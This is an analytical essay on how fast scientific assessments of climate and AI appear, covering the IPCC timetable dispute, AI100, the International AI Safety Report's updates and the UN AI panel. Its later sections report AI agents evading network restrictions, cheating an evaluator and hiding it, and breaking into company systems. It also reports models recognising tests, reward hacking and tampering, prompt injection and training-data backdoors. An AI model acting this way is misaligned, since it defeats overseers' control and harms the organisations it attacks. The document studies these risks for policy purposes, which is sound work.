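Several governments and observers think the arguments about inclusion are partly a pretext. After the Bangkok session, France criticised "attempts to arbitrarily slow down and postpone" the reports. A government source from a developed country had already dismissed some of the arguments as "quibbling", according to The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026). Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia told Carbon Brief that the countries opposing the 2028 timetable were similar to those that had slowed or blocked UN negotiations on cutting emissions.

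The accused governments reply that others are bringing politics into the timetable. Saudi Arabia said in Addis Ababa that the political priorities of "a select group" should not drive the work plan at the expense of developing countries. It has also pressed for the panel to settle the timetable formally. The Third World Network reported that Saudi Arabia objected when the organisers left the timetable off the provisional agenda for Bangkok, and argued that planning one year at a time undermined the quality of the work.

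Saudi Arabia's objection in Bangkok, and the dates that it and India proposed, suggest that both governments want some timetable. They are still open to the narrower charge that they want the reports on impacts and emission cuts to miss the stocktake, because their dates would have that result. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, thinks that there is clearly obstruction but that some of the comments on inclusion are legitimate. Fielder-Cook similarly considered the concerns about fairness in climate modelling genuine, but suspected that governments were using the complaints about timing and capacity to hide reasons they would not state publicly.

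### The dispute reaches the budget

Until 2026 the deadlock did not delay the scientists' work. The competing timetables required the same work in the early years, so governments could approve each year's activities without agreeing the report dates. From 2027 the timetables put author meetings and reviews in different months. A budget for that year could therefore favour one timetable, and governments began to object to budget proposals for that reason.

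The Addis Ababa session ran past its scheduled end, and many delegates from small island states and the least developed countries had to leave. Skea suspended the session without an approved budget, as Varadhan (2026) reported in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*. The IPCC still had money, but without that approval its secretariat could not have spent it on author meetings or even routine work in 2027. In November, scientists working on the reports published an open letter about the funding and timetable, which Berwyn (2026) covered in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*.

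Governments resumed the session online on 1 December and agreed on a partial budget early on 4 December. Skea called it a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's press release was more positive. Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, called the release "misleading" because work would continue only under very difficult conditions, according to remarks in the French newspaper Le Figaro relayed by Carbon Brief. Governments put off the decision on the timetable again, to March 2027. Skea had said in the spring that publishing all three reports in time for the stocktake would require a decision by the end of 2026.

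### Speed and participation

A quicker procedure can also exclude people, as the online session did. More than 30 African governments had warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries took part. An in-person meeting would have been fairer to them but harder to arrange before the money ran out.

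Slow talks do not guarantee participation either. The delegates who had to leave Addis Ababa came largely from the countries that wanted the faster timetable. In Bangkok, some members with limited resources had stayed away because the timetable was not on the provisional agenda, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Poorer countries can lose out from three years of argument over the length of reviews, as well as from short reviews.

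The IPCC decides by consensus, so a minority of governments can keep it from setting any date. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can decide by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, but outvoting governments on the timetable would be risky for the IPCC, which needs the same governments to approve its summaries later. A new panel could avoid much of the problem by putting its publication dates in its founding rules. Governments that wanted a slower schedule would then have to persuade the others to change it. The founders would still have to fund help for countries that could not otherwise keep up, and decide how much time to allow for review.

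A dispute over ten months would matter far more for an AI panel than it does in climate science. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon of the best systems grows about sevenfold in that period. Governments without leading AI companies would have good reason to ask for time to check evidence that comes mostly from a few foreign firms, but a government that wanted to keep the report from influencing a negotiation could give the same reason for delay.

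## 2016 to February 2026: the International AI Safety Report and its interim updates

Every five years, a panel of experts reviews the state of AI for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University. The study's founders intend it to continue for at least a century. The panels reported in September 2016, September 2021 and November 2026. The International AI Safety Report, which governments set up in 2023, comes out about once a year, and in 2025 it added interim updates on the grounds that a year was too long to wait.

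### What Stanford's panel could not foresee in 2021

AI100's organisers assembled their first panel in a hurry, and some readers complained that its members came from too few countries and fields. The organisers took longer over the second edition, according to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). They considered more than 100 proposals for preparatory workshops, held two workshops in 2019, and settled the panel's instructions that summer. The 17 members started work in autumn 2020 and published their report a year later.

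The early start affected the content. Two of the report's 14 questions came from the workshops, one on using AI to predict people's behavior, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other on using AI to care for people. No question dealt specifically with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, although OpenAI had presented its model GPT-3 in 2020, before the panel began work. The panel covered these models in a few paragraphs of AI100's chapter *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?* It noted that several could write news stories, poems and computer code that readers often couldn't tell from human work. But the panel thought they had no deep understanding of the text they processed, which limited their usefulness in many sensitive applications.

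In other chapters the panel listed independent mathematical discovery as an open problem and judged that the field was still far from fully general AI. It thought AI systems would probably stay very far from human abilities without a closer connection to the physical world. OpenAI released ChatGPT fourteen months later. By November 2026 the next panel said AI was already transforming fields including mathematics, software development and the creative industries, all of which people had believed to be beyond its reach. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reprints the panel's main conclusions, including that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be.

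The 2021 panel's judgments were reasonable on the evidence it had. It was also right that the rapid progress on driverless cars hoped for five years earlier had not happened. But AI100 had no way to revise the report when the evidence changed, and it published its next one almost four years after ChatGPT came out.

The 2026 panel, 12 people led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, warned that its findings would already be outdated when they reached readers, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. The panel also concluded that scaling, which means building AI with ever more data and computing power, was running into limits on both. That is compatible with the acceleration METR had reported at Anthropic five days earlier, which METR attributes mostly to AI's help with research. But a minister who read only the panel's passage on scaling might well expect progress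 to slow.

Each AI100 panel answers the same 12 standing questions so that readers can compare the answers over decades, and five years is a sensible interval for that. Keeping ministers up to date was never AI100's main purpose. Early on, it spun off a separate annual report, the AI Index, to provide current data.

### From Bletchley Park to the second full report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted evidence for decisions about general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. The British hosts asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair a review of the science.

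| Step | Date | Time since previous step | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | November 2023 | – | – |
| Interim report | May 2024 | 6 months | Capabilities, risks and ways to reduce them |
| First full report | January 2025 | 8 months | The same, in more depth |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | 9 months | Capabilities and what they imply for risks |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | 1 month | Safeguards and risk management |
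| Second full report | February 2026 | 2 months | Capabilities, emerging risks and their management |

The interim report came out shortly before the international AI summit in Seoul, and the two full reports came out shortly before the summits in Paris and New Delhi. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for the second full report, said the findings would inform discussions in India later that month. The summits gave the writers deadlines that no single government could easily move. IPCC authors, by contrast, have had to start drafting without knowing when their reports are due.

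Planning was also much faster than at the IPCC. Two advisers helped Bengio plan the second full report from February to July 2025, and the report came out about half a year later. The IPCC's Working Group I took 28 months just to get its authors in place for the sixth assessment.

Most of the difference comes from what governments are allowed to do. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member of the advisory panel for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers decide which comments to act on, and Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text. Unlike at an IPCC approval session, no government can hold up a sentence.

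The drawback of publishing without government consensus is that no government has agreed to any sentence of the report. In their October 2025 article, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the first Key Update had the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. But according to the disclaimer in the second full report, its contents do not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. "Backing" here means that a government nominated someone to comment. China is among the 29 countries that did so for the second full report, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is not. A government that important could have stopped the report under the IPCC's consensus rule. Bengio's rules allowed the report to come out on time, but the US government can treat it as other people's opinion.

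The arrangement also depends heavily on Britain. The British government owns the copyright. Of the 14 people listed in the secretariat for the second full report, nine work at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. A small secretariat under one chair can work quickly, but it would be easier to close than a UN body if a future British government lost interest.

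### Results that arrived after the text was closed

Writing of the first full report ended on 5 December 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced test results for a new reasoning model, o3, that were much better than those of earlier models in programming, mathematics and science. Rewriting chapters that had already been reviewed would probably have delayed the report past the Paris summit. Bengio instead added a note in his own name. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written. He also cautioned that there was no public information yet about o3's performance in real use.

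The note took little effort, and it was possible because the chair had final say. It also shows why review takes time. OpenAI had announced that o3 scored about 25% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. When the company released a version of the model in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version in December, so both figures may be correct, but anyone who relied on the first announcement would have greatly overestimated the performance of the model the public could use.

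### The First Key Update: capabilities and risks

Bengio's team published the First Key Update on 15 October 2025. The update explained that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report to follow. As a second reason for publishing, it argued that people get used to each advance so quickly that they find it hard to keep an accurate sense of how fast AI is improving. In January, reasoning models were new and nobody was sure what they would lead to. By October, millions of people used them every day, and results that would have been startling a year earlier got only a brief mention in product announcements.

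The update covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and left out most of the full report's other subjects. Its main finding was that reasoning models had brought large gains in mathematics, coding and science, mostly on problems whose answers are easy to check. Developers had achieved these gains through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and largely without bigger training runs. A limit on training compute set early in 2025 would therefore have missed much of the year's progress.

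On cyberattacks, the team cited a study in which leading models had one attempt to write a working attack that reproduced a known software vulnerability. Their success rate rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown flaws, while GPT-5 found 22. Because defenders can use the same skills to patch software, the team did not conclude that attackers had gained an advantage.

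The evidence on biological weapons was less direct. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make such a weapon. They also could not show that the models were dangerous, so they faced the evidence dilemma and chose to act before the evidence was clear.

The team also reported that some models could recognise when researchers were testing them and change their behaviour. If that becomes common, it will affect every later assessment, because panels that review test results need the tests to show how models normally behave.

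The update was quick to prepare by the standards of scientific assessment. Its estimate of the time horizon ran to August 2025, so the evidence was about two months old when the update was published, similar to the first full report's. It saved time by covering fewer subjects and coming out between the annual editions. Companies and civil society groups still took part. *First key update* (2025), a web page about the document from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names four Australian organisations that contributed.

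### The Second Key Update: safeguards

Six weeks later the team published an update on what developers, researchers and governments were doing to reduce the risks. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) gave a reason for publishing it that followed from the first update: models had become capable enough for companies to adopt stronger protections, and policymakers needed to know whether these worked. It is roughly an eighth as long as the full report that followed in February.

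It found some progress. At least 12 companies, more than twice as many as a year earlier, had published frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe the tests and precautions they plan to use as their models become more capable. Developers were combining several safeguards so that one could catch what another missed, an approach known as defence-in-depth. They had also become somewhat better at preventing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides or inserts instructions that get a model to ignore its rules.

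The safeguards were still easy to defeat. Given ten attempts, attackers succeeded with prompt injection about half the time, and one study that invited the public to try collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. Another study found that an attacker could make a model of any size misbehave in response to a particular phrase by adding as few as 250 documents to its training data. Researchers published that result in October, and the team got it to governments within weeks. Attacking a model seemed to be getting cheaper relative to defending it.

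Bengio and colleagues also found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work outside the laboratory. They attributed these gaps partly to how quickly developers release new models, which leaves no time to evaluate the safeguards on the old ones under realistic conditions. Interim updates can report the gaps sooner, but they can't supply the missing evidence.

Both updates supplemented the January 2025 report, and there is no sign that any has followed the February 2026 report. Australian officials still counted two Key Updates, both from 2025, when they last revised their page on 1 June 2026. The first update came out less than nine months after the January 2025 report, whereas by December 2026 ten months had passed since the February 2026 report. The UN's new scientific panel published an assessment in July, which may have made another update seem less urgent, but the reason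 for the first update still applied.

### How quickly the figures aged

The table compares four measures at the start of 2025, in the October update and at the end of the year. GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The time horizon is for a 50% chance of success. The first two columns of figures come from the article by Bengio and colleagues. The last column combines scores that Google and OpenAI announced in November and December 2025 with METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

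| Measure | Start of 2025 | October 2025 update | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5% | about 25% | about 38% |
| GPQA Diamond | about 75% | about 85% | about 93% |
| FrontierMath | about 10% | about 25% | about 40% |
| Time horizon | about 40 minutes | over 2 hours | nearly 5 hours |

The first full report did not mention Humanity's Last Exam, because researchers released the test only days before the report appeared. The October update's figure for the test was out of date in less than five weeks, when Google announced on 18 November that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 37.5% without web search or other tools. By the end of the year, GPQA Diamond was of little use for comparing the best models, because they all scored close to the maximum.

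METR's November 2026 estimate of the time horizon is about a working week, roughly eight times the estimate from the end of 2025. METR changed its set of tasks twice in between, so the comparison is approximate, but no plausible correction would make the older estimate accurate for current systems.

Readers could also misunderstand the team's choice of figures. The October update gave the time horizon as over two hours, for tasks that agents complete half the time. In the second full report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" evidently refers to a stricter standard, closer to METR's 80% horizon, but someone who read both documents might conclude that AI had got worse over the winter. A series of updates would be easier to follow if it always reported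 the same measures, even if the writers added better ones later.

More general statements also aged, but more slowly. In February 2026 the team considered it plausible that progress by 2030 would slow down, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Nine months later METR estimated that such acceleration was already under way at one company. The February statement was still correct, since it allowed for that outcome, but it gave governments no reason to expect the acceleration so soon.

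Forecasts could keep a report useful for longer by telling readers where AI is likely to stand when they read it. The second full report used new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The record of AI forecasts suggests some caution. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. An assessment panel would find it awkward to rely on forecasts from people who sell AI, but it could tell readers that everyone else's recent forecasts have tended to underestimate progress.

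### Findings that stayed valid

Other findings, such as the weakness of safeguards, held from one publication to the next, and many of these matter more to a policymaker than a benchmark score. The November update found that determined attackers could usually get past safeguards, and the February report again described safety testing as unreliable. Developers had found it harder to detect dangerous capabilities before release because tests had loopholes and some models could recognise when they were being tested.

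The evidence on biological weapons also changed little. In October companies could not rule out that their models would help amateurs develop such weapons, and in February no one could say anything more definite. The number of companies with a safety framework also stayed at 12. Most of their risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

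Evidence on the economic effects of AI was patchy throughout. In October the team found that more than half of the professional developers in one survey used AI tools regularly, but that effects on the labour market as a whole were limited and evidence on productivity was mixed. Such effects take years to appear in statistics, and researchers then have to separate them from everything else that affects employment. A year later, according to Constantin, the 2026 AI100 panel similarly found that AI's economic impact does not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, even though investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms.

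A government that sees the same sentence in three successive publications should not assume that nothing has changed. A statement such as "the evidence is limited" can remain true for years because nobody has done the research, and the danger may grow in the meantime. Still, this stability suggests that the team could safely leave parts of the report alone for a year and concentrate its updates on capabilities, cyberattacks and whatever else is changing fastest.

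The 2025 updates came fairly close to that, but their timing was less helpful. No new assessment of capabilities appeared for almost nine months after January 2025, and then two appeared within four months. An update in July would have divided the year more evenly. With the same two-month delay before publication, the oldest evidence a reader had to rely on would have been about eight months old instead of more than ten.

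### What more frequent reports cost

The Second Key Update probably received less review because it was produced quickly. The advisory panel commented on it, and it lists 23 senior advisers, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu. Beyond these two groups, it thanks only three people for comments. The second full report lists 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and about 70 individuals as reviewers. The update needed fewer reviewers because it was shorter and mostly technical, but a mistake about how a safeguard works in, say, Kenya or Indonesia would have been easier to miss.

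The work also fell on a small group. The nine people who held the main writing posts on the second full report had all worked on the Second Key Update a few months earlier, when the full report must already have been well advanced. Many contributors also have full-time jobs at universities and research institutes. The IPCC's experience with special reports suggests that contributors can't sustain this workload indefinitely without more staff. It is understandable that nobody was eager to write a third update in the summer of 2026, even if one would have been useful.

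Policymakers also had more to read. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the team produced two full reports and two updates. The second full report alone has about 150 pages before its glossary and references. The updates did not change the text of the January 2025 report, so a reader in December 2025 had to work out which parts of it were still current. An online edition with dated chapters, similar to what Katharine Hayhoe proposed for the IPCC, would avoid this.

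The full report has also narrowed in scope. The 2025 edition discussed bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. The 2026 edition leaves these out to focus on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio wrote that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN panel's work. He did not give speed as a reason, but a narrower report is easier to produce on a yearly schedule. The omissions matter more to some countries than to others. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the Global South safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and called fair access to data and computing power essential. Governments with these priorities have more reason to look to the UN panel, which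 has a broader mandate.

### Whether governments used the updates

There is little public evidence that governments used the Key Updates. The clearest example is Australia, whose representative on the advisory panel was Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a short summary of the first update and linked its findings to a need for more work on governing AI, to protect people and businesses and to gain the benefits. Bengio's team makes no policy recommendations, so the department drew that conclusion itself. The summary is evidence that officials read the update and thought it worth passing on, but it does not connect the findings to any decision.

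The updates may have had effects that are hard to see. Officials rarely cite the documents that persuaded them, and an update may help a ministry mainly by preventing it from relying on an old number. The findings on training compute, for instance, would be useful to anyone drafting a compute threshold.

Still, the Key Updates had no equivalent of the meetings that helped make the ozone panels effective. The parties to the Montreal Protocol received each assessment about a year before a meeting that could tighten the limits. Bengio's team published its updates in October and November 2025, about three months before the next AI summit, which had no binding limits to adjust. A government alarmed by the First Key Update's figures on cyberattacks could change its own laws, but it had no international body to take a proposal to.

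## 2026: the UN scientific panel's annual report and its brief on a recent incident

Unlike the Key Updates, the UN's scientific panel on AI has a regular meeting of governments to report to. A General Assembly resolution created both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN members where the panel presents a report each year. The Dialogue cannot set binding rules, so governments cannot use it to tighten a limit as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did. But the panel has worked quickly. It published its first report within four months of its first meeting, and in September 2026 it assessed a serious AI incident two months after the companies involved disclosed it.

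### Seventeen months to create the panel, under five to write the report

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary group of experts on AI in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed the panel and the Dialogue in 2024, and governments included both proposals that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The dates in the table come mostly from the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel.

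| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Governments adopt the Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | – |
| General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | 11 months |
| Call for members closes | 31 October 2025 | 2 months |
| General Assembly appoints 40 members | February 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| Panel holds its first meeting | 3 March 2026 | A few weeks |
| Panel publishes its preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | 4 months |

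Governments took about 17 months to create the panel. Its members then finished their report less than five months after they were appointed.

Negotiating the resolution took most of the 17 months. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, said the panel's independence was one difficulty. She told the General Assembly in June that developing countries know what it means to depend on systems they did not build and cannot inspect (UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026)). Choosing the members took about five more months. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and Guterres proposed a list of 40 that balanced regions, disciplines and genders.

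In the meantime, the time horizon of the best AI systems rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to very roughly 12 hours in February 2026. But governments only have to go through this delay once. If they had waited for the July 2026 incident before starting and then taken just as long, the first report would have come out in spring 2028.

### How 40 people wrote a report in four months

Bengio described the process at the same June briefing. The panel split into seven working groups, covering subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and members could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. The whole panel met online every week, and most members had two or three meetings a week. A small editorial group, formed at a meeting in Madrid in April, handled urgent decisions.

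By comparison, the IPCC's Working Group I took four months in 2017 to get from a draft outline to one that governments approved.

Ressa said the members had found it remarkably easy to agree across national lines, despite moments of "hair-tearing frustration". She had reason to present the panel's work favourably, but scientists serving in a personal capacity could plausibly agree faster than delegations with instructions. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists members from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The two Americans could take part without their government having to support the result.

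The panel's speed limited the report. Bengio said it was clear from the start that the report could not be comprehensive, and Guterres called it a "downpayment" at its launch, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Ressa warned that 40 people who have to agree will move towards the centre, so governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The report represents a broad consensus, though, and its disclaimer says that no member is expected to endorse every point. A minister would still find it hard to tell which warnings the panel had softened to reach that consensus.

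Some of the evidence was also out of date when the report came out. The panel cited a study that found the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. In January, METR had already put the doubling time at 89 days. The panel worked fast enough to have used the newer figure, and probably missed it because 40 people had so much to cover in four months. This kind of slip is easier to correct in an annual report than in one that has to last seven years.

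### Which rules save time

The panel must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It may also publish thematic briefs, which are short assessments of single issues, when it considers them necessary. Its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. The table compares these rules with the IPCC's.

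| Matter | IPCC | UN panel on AI | Time saved by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication dates | Governments agree them for each cycle | One report a year, for the Global Dialogue | Potentially years of dispute |
| Outline | Governments approve it | Members decide | Several months |
| Authors | Working groups choose them for each report | The 40 members, already in place | Many months, after the first report |
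| Outside review | Three formal rounds | Informal consultation, if members want it | Several months |
| Approval | Governments, line by line | None outside the panel | Weeks |
| Short reports | Governments commission them | Members decide | Months or years |
| Policy advice | No prescriptions | No prescriptions | None |

The panel's fixed schedule and standing membership probably save more time than its freedom from government approval, though that freedom attracts the most attention. No government has to agree that a report should come out in 2027, and the panel does not need to recruit hundreds of authors before it can start.

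Dropping the formal outside reviews also saves months but increases the risk of error. Almost 1,900 people commented on Working Group I's last report. The UN panel may consult outside experts informally, and Bengio told the Assembly that it might set up a more regular way of doing so. That would slow the panel somewhat, but a single three- or four-week review would still fit into a year.

Excluding military uses probably made the resolution easier to agree on, since governments are least willing to share evidence about their own weapons. But it also means the panel can examine only civilian uses of AI, even though a system that can find weaknesses in a company's network may be just as useful to an army.

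At the June briefing the European Union told the co-chairs that AI was developing faster than annual reports could follow, and asked what they planned to do between reports. It suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, including cybersecurity, education and AI's effect on children. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", which the rules that governments set for the panel do not allow.

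### The Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around restrictions on their network access. They communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. This summary comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the page where the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief.

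Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. It had already reported the attack to the police, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse if the agents had entered a hospital or a power grid.

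The panel had published its preliminary report two weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, while the agents' activity was still going on or only just over. The report warned that there was no scientific guarantee agents would follow instructions, and that some already did not. Its example of systems violating safety instructions to avoid being shut down came from the laboratory. Nobody had yet told the public about the more serious case, so the members could not have included it even if they had reported monthly.

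On 26 August OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the incident. The panel published its brief on 21 September, 67 days after Hugging Face's announcement and 26 days after those reports. Some of its evidence was therefore less than a month old, a shorter lag than the Key Updates or the IPCC has achieved.

The panel saved time by relying on the two companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by METR and earlier research on how AI agents behave. This is normal for an assessment, but it meant the panel could be only as thorough as its sources. In August, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything. If a company kept an incident secret, the panel could not assess it.

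The panel also saved time by publishing an "advance unedited version". It plans to put updated versions at the same web address and list the earlier ones below, so readers can see which version is current. This is close to the rolling updates that Katharine Hayhoe wanted from the IPCC. But an early version may contain mistakes, and some people who quote it won't check for corrections.

### What the panel concluded and what it left open

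The brief defines loss of control over an autonomous AI system as the point when people can no longer count on steering it, limiting what it does or shutting it down. Researchers had long warned that this could happen if a system had a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that let it do so. Bengio said all three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

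One lesson the panel drew was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that safeguards were not improving as fast as AI's capabilities. The other, which it considered more serious, was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

The brief explains how training can have this effect. A system rewarded for a high score may learn to get the score without doing what its developers wanted (reward hacking). It may also interfere with the process that produces the score (reward tampering). More capable systems are better at finding such loopholes and hiding that they used them.

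What governments should do depends on which lesson matters more. If careless security was the main problem, companies can fix it with existing methods. If training produces agents that look for ways around their restrictions, better security will help for now but may fail once agents can understand the safeguards and plan around them. A single incident involving both problems cannot show which matters more, so the panel needed the wider research.

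The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It said that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people would keep control of more capable agents, but it did not predict that they would lose it. Leaving out an estimate seems right, because there is no long record of similar incidents to base one on, and a number from the panel would have looked more reliable than it was.

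The brief also made no recommendations. It reviewed practices that other industries use to manage serious risks, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, and offered them as options. It also observed that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a strong argument for sharing incident reports, though the panel did not present it as advice.

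Most readers probably missed the distinction between options and recommendations. UN News, the UN's own news service, headlined its story *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), and Global Issues republished the story. UN News also reported that "current firewalls" were unravelling, whereas the press release had said this about the traditional model of safeguarding, a much broader idea. The press release itself quoted a panel member saying that existing safeguards need adapting and new ones need developing.

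### The Security Council meets two days later

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including a possible loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry more accessible, and that this brings the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

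Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted rapid incident reporting and common standards for measuring AI capabilities. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, alongside ways to verify what the most advanced systems can do (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

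The United States rejected new international controls on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said concerns about control were no reason to pause AI development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He also warned that international discussions must not drift towards global governance.

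China was more favourable to a UN role. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer international cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report by the state news agency Xinhua. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. That position falls short of a commitment to accept inspections or limits. Russia agreed that humans must control AI but wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

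### Whether the brief influenced anyone

The panel timed the brief for the week when world leaders gather in New York, and Bengio addressed the Council two days after it came out. Most of what happened at that meeting has explanations other than the brief.

The Council had debated AI a year earlier, when Bengio also briefed it, months before the panel had any members (CADE Project's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*). France's decision to invite the head of Hugging Face suggests that it had the incident in mind, but the incident had been public since July, so France did not need the brief to know about it. Altman and Amodei also had direct knowledge of the risks they described.

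The American position also predated the brief. On 25 June, before the panel had published anything, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that on the same day the administration rejected efforts to create a global framework. The brief did not change that position in September, and there is no public sign that it changed China's.

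The brief was at least ready in time to be useful. Delegations without AI experts could read an account of the incident that neither OpenAI nor a rival government had written. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, used the panel's account to explain the incident to its readers. A government preparing for the Council might have used it the same way. Evidence of real influence would be more specific, such as a ministry citing the brief when it changed a rule or proposed a shared reporting system.

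The incident had prompted inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general by early November (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026, *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*). Unlike the panel, these bodies can demand documents from OpenAI. If they publish their findings, these could be valuable evidence for a later version of the brief.

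### Criticism of the panel

Nguyen and colleagues worry that calling agents "rogue" or "misaligned" will help companies avoid responsibility, because investigators may focus on the model's behavior instead of the managers who designed and approved the test. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar complaint about the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that a harmful shortcut was the logical result of giving them a fixed goal and weak constraints. They would have preferred the panel to examine who was legally liable.

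The panel was less one-sided than this suggests. The brief attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and the press release says the immediate lesson is about poor cybersecurity. The critics' explanation also resembles the panel's account of reward hacking, since both describe systems that exploit the incentives their developers gave them. The critics and the panel differ mainly over what to do. If misalignment is an unsolved scientific problem, punishing OpenAI will not solve it, although the threat of punishment might make companies more careful until someone does.

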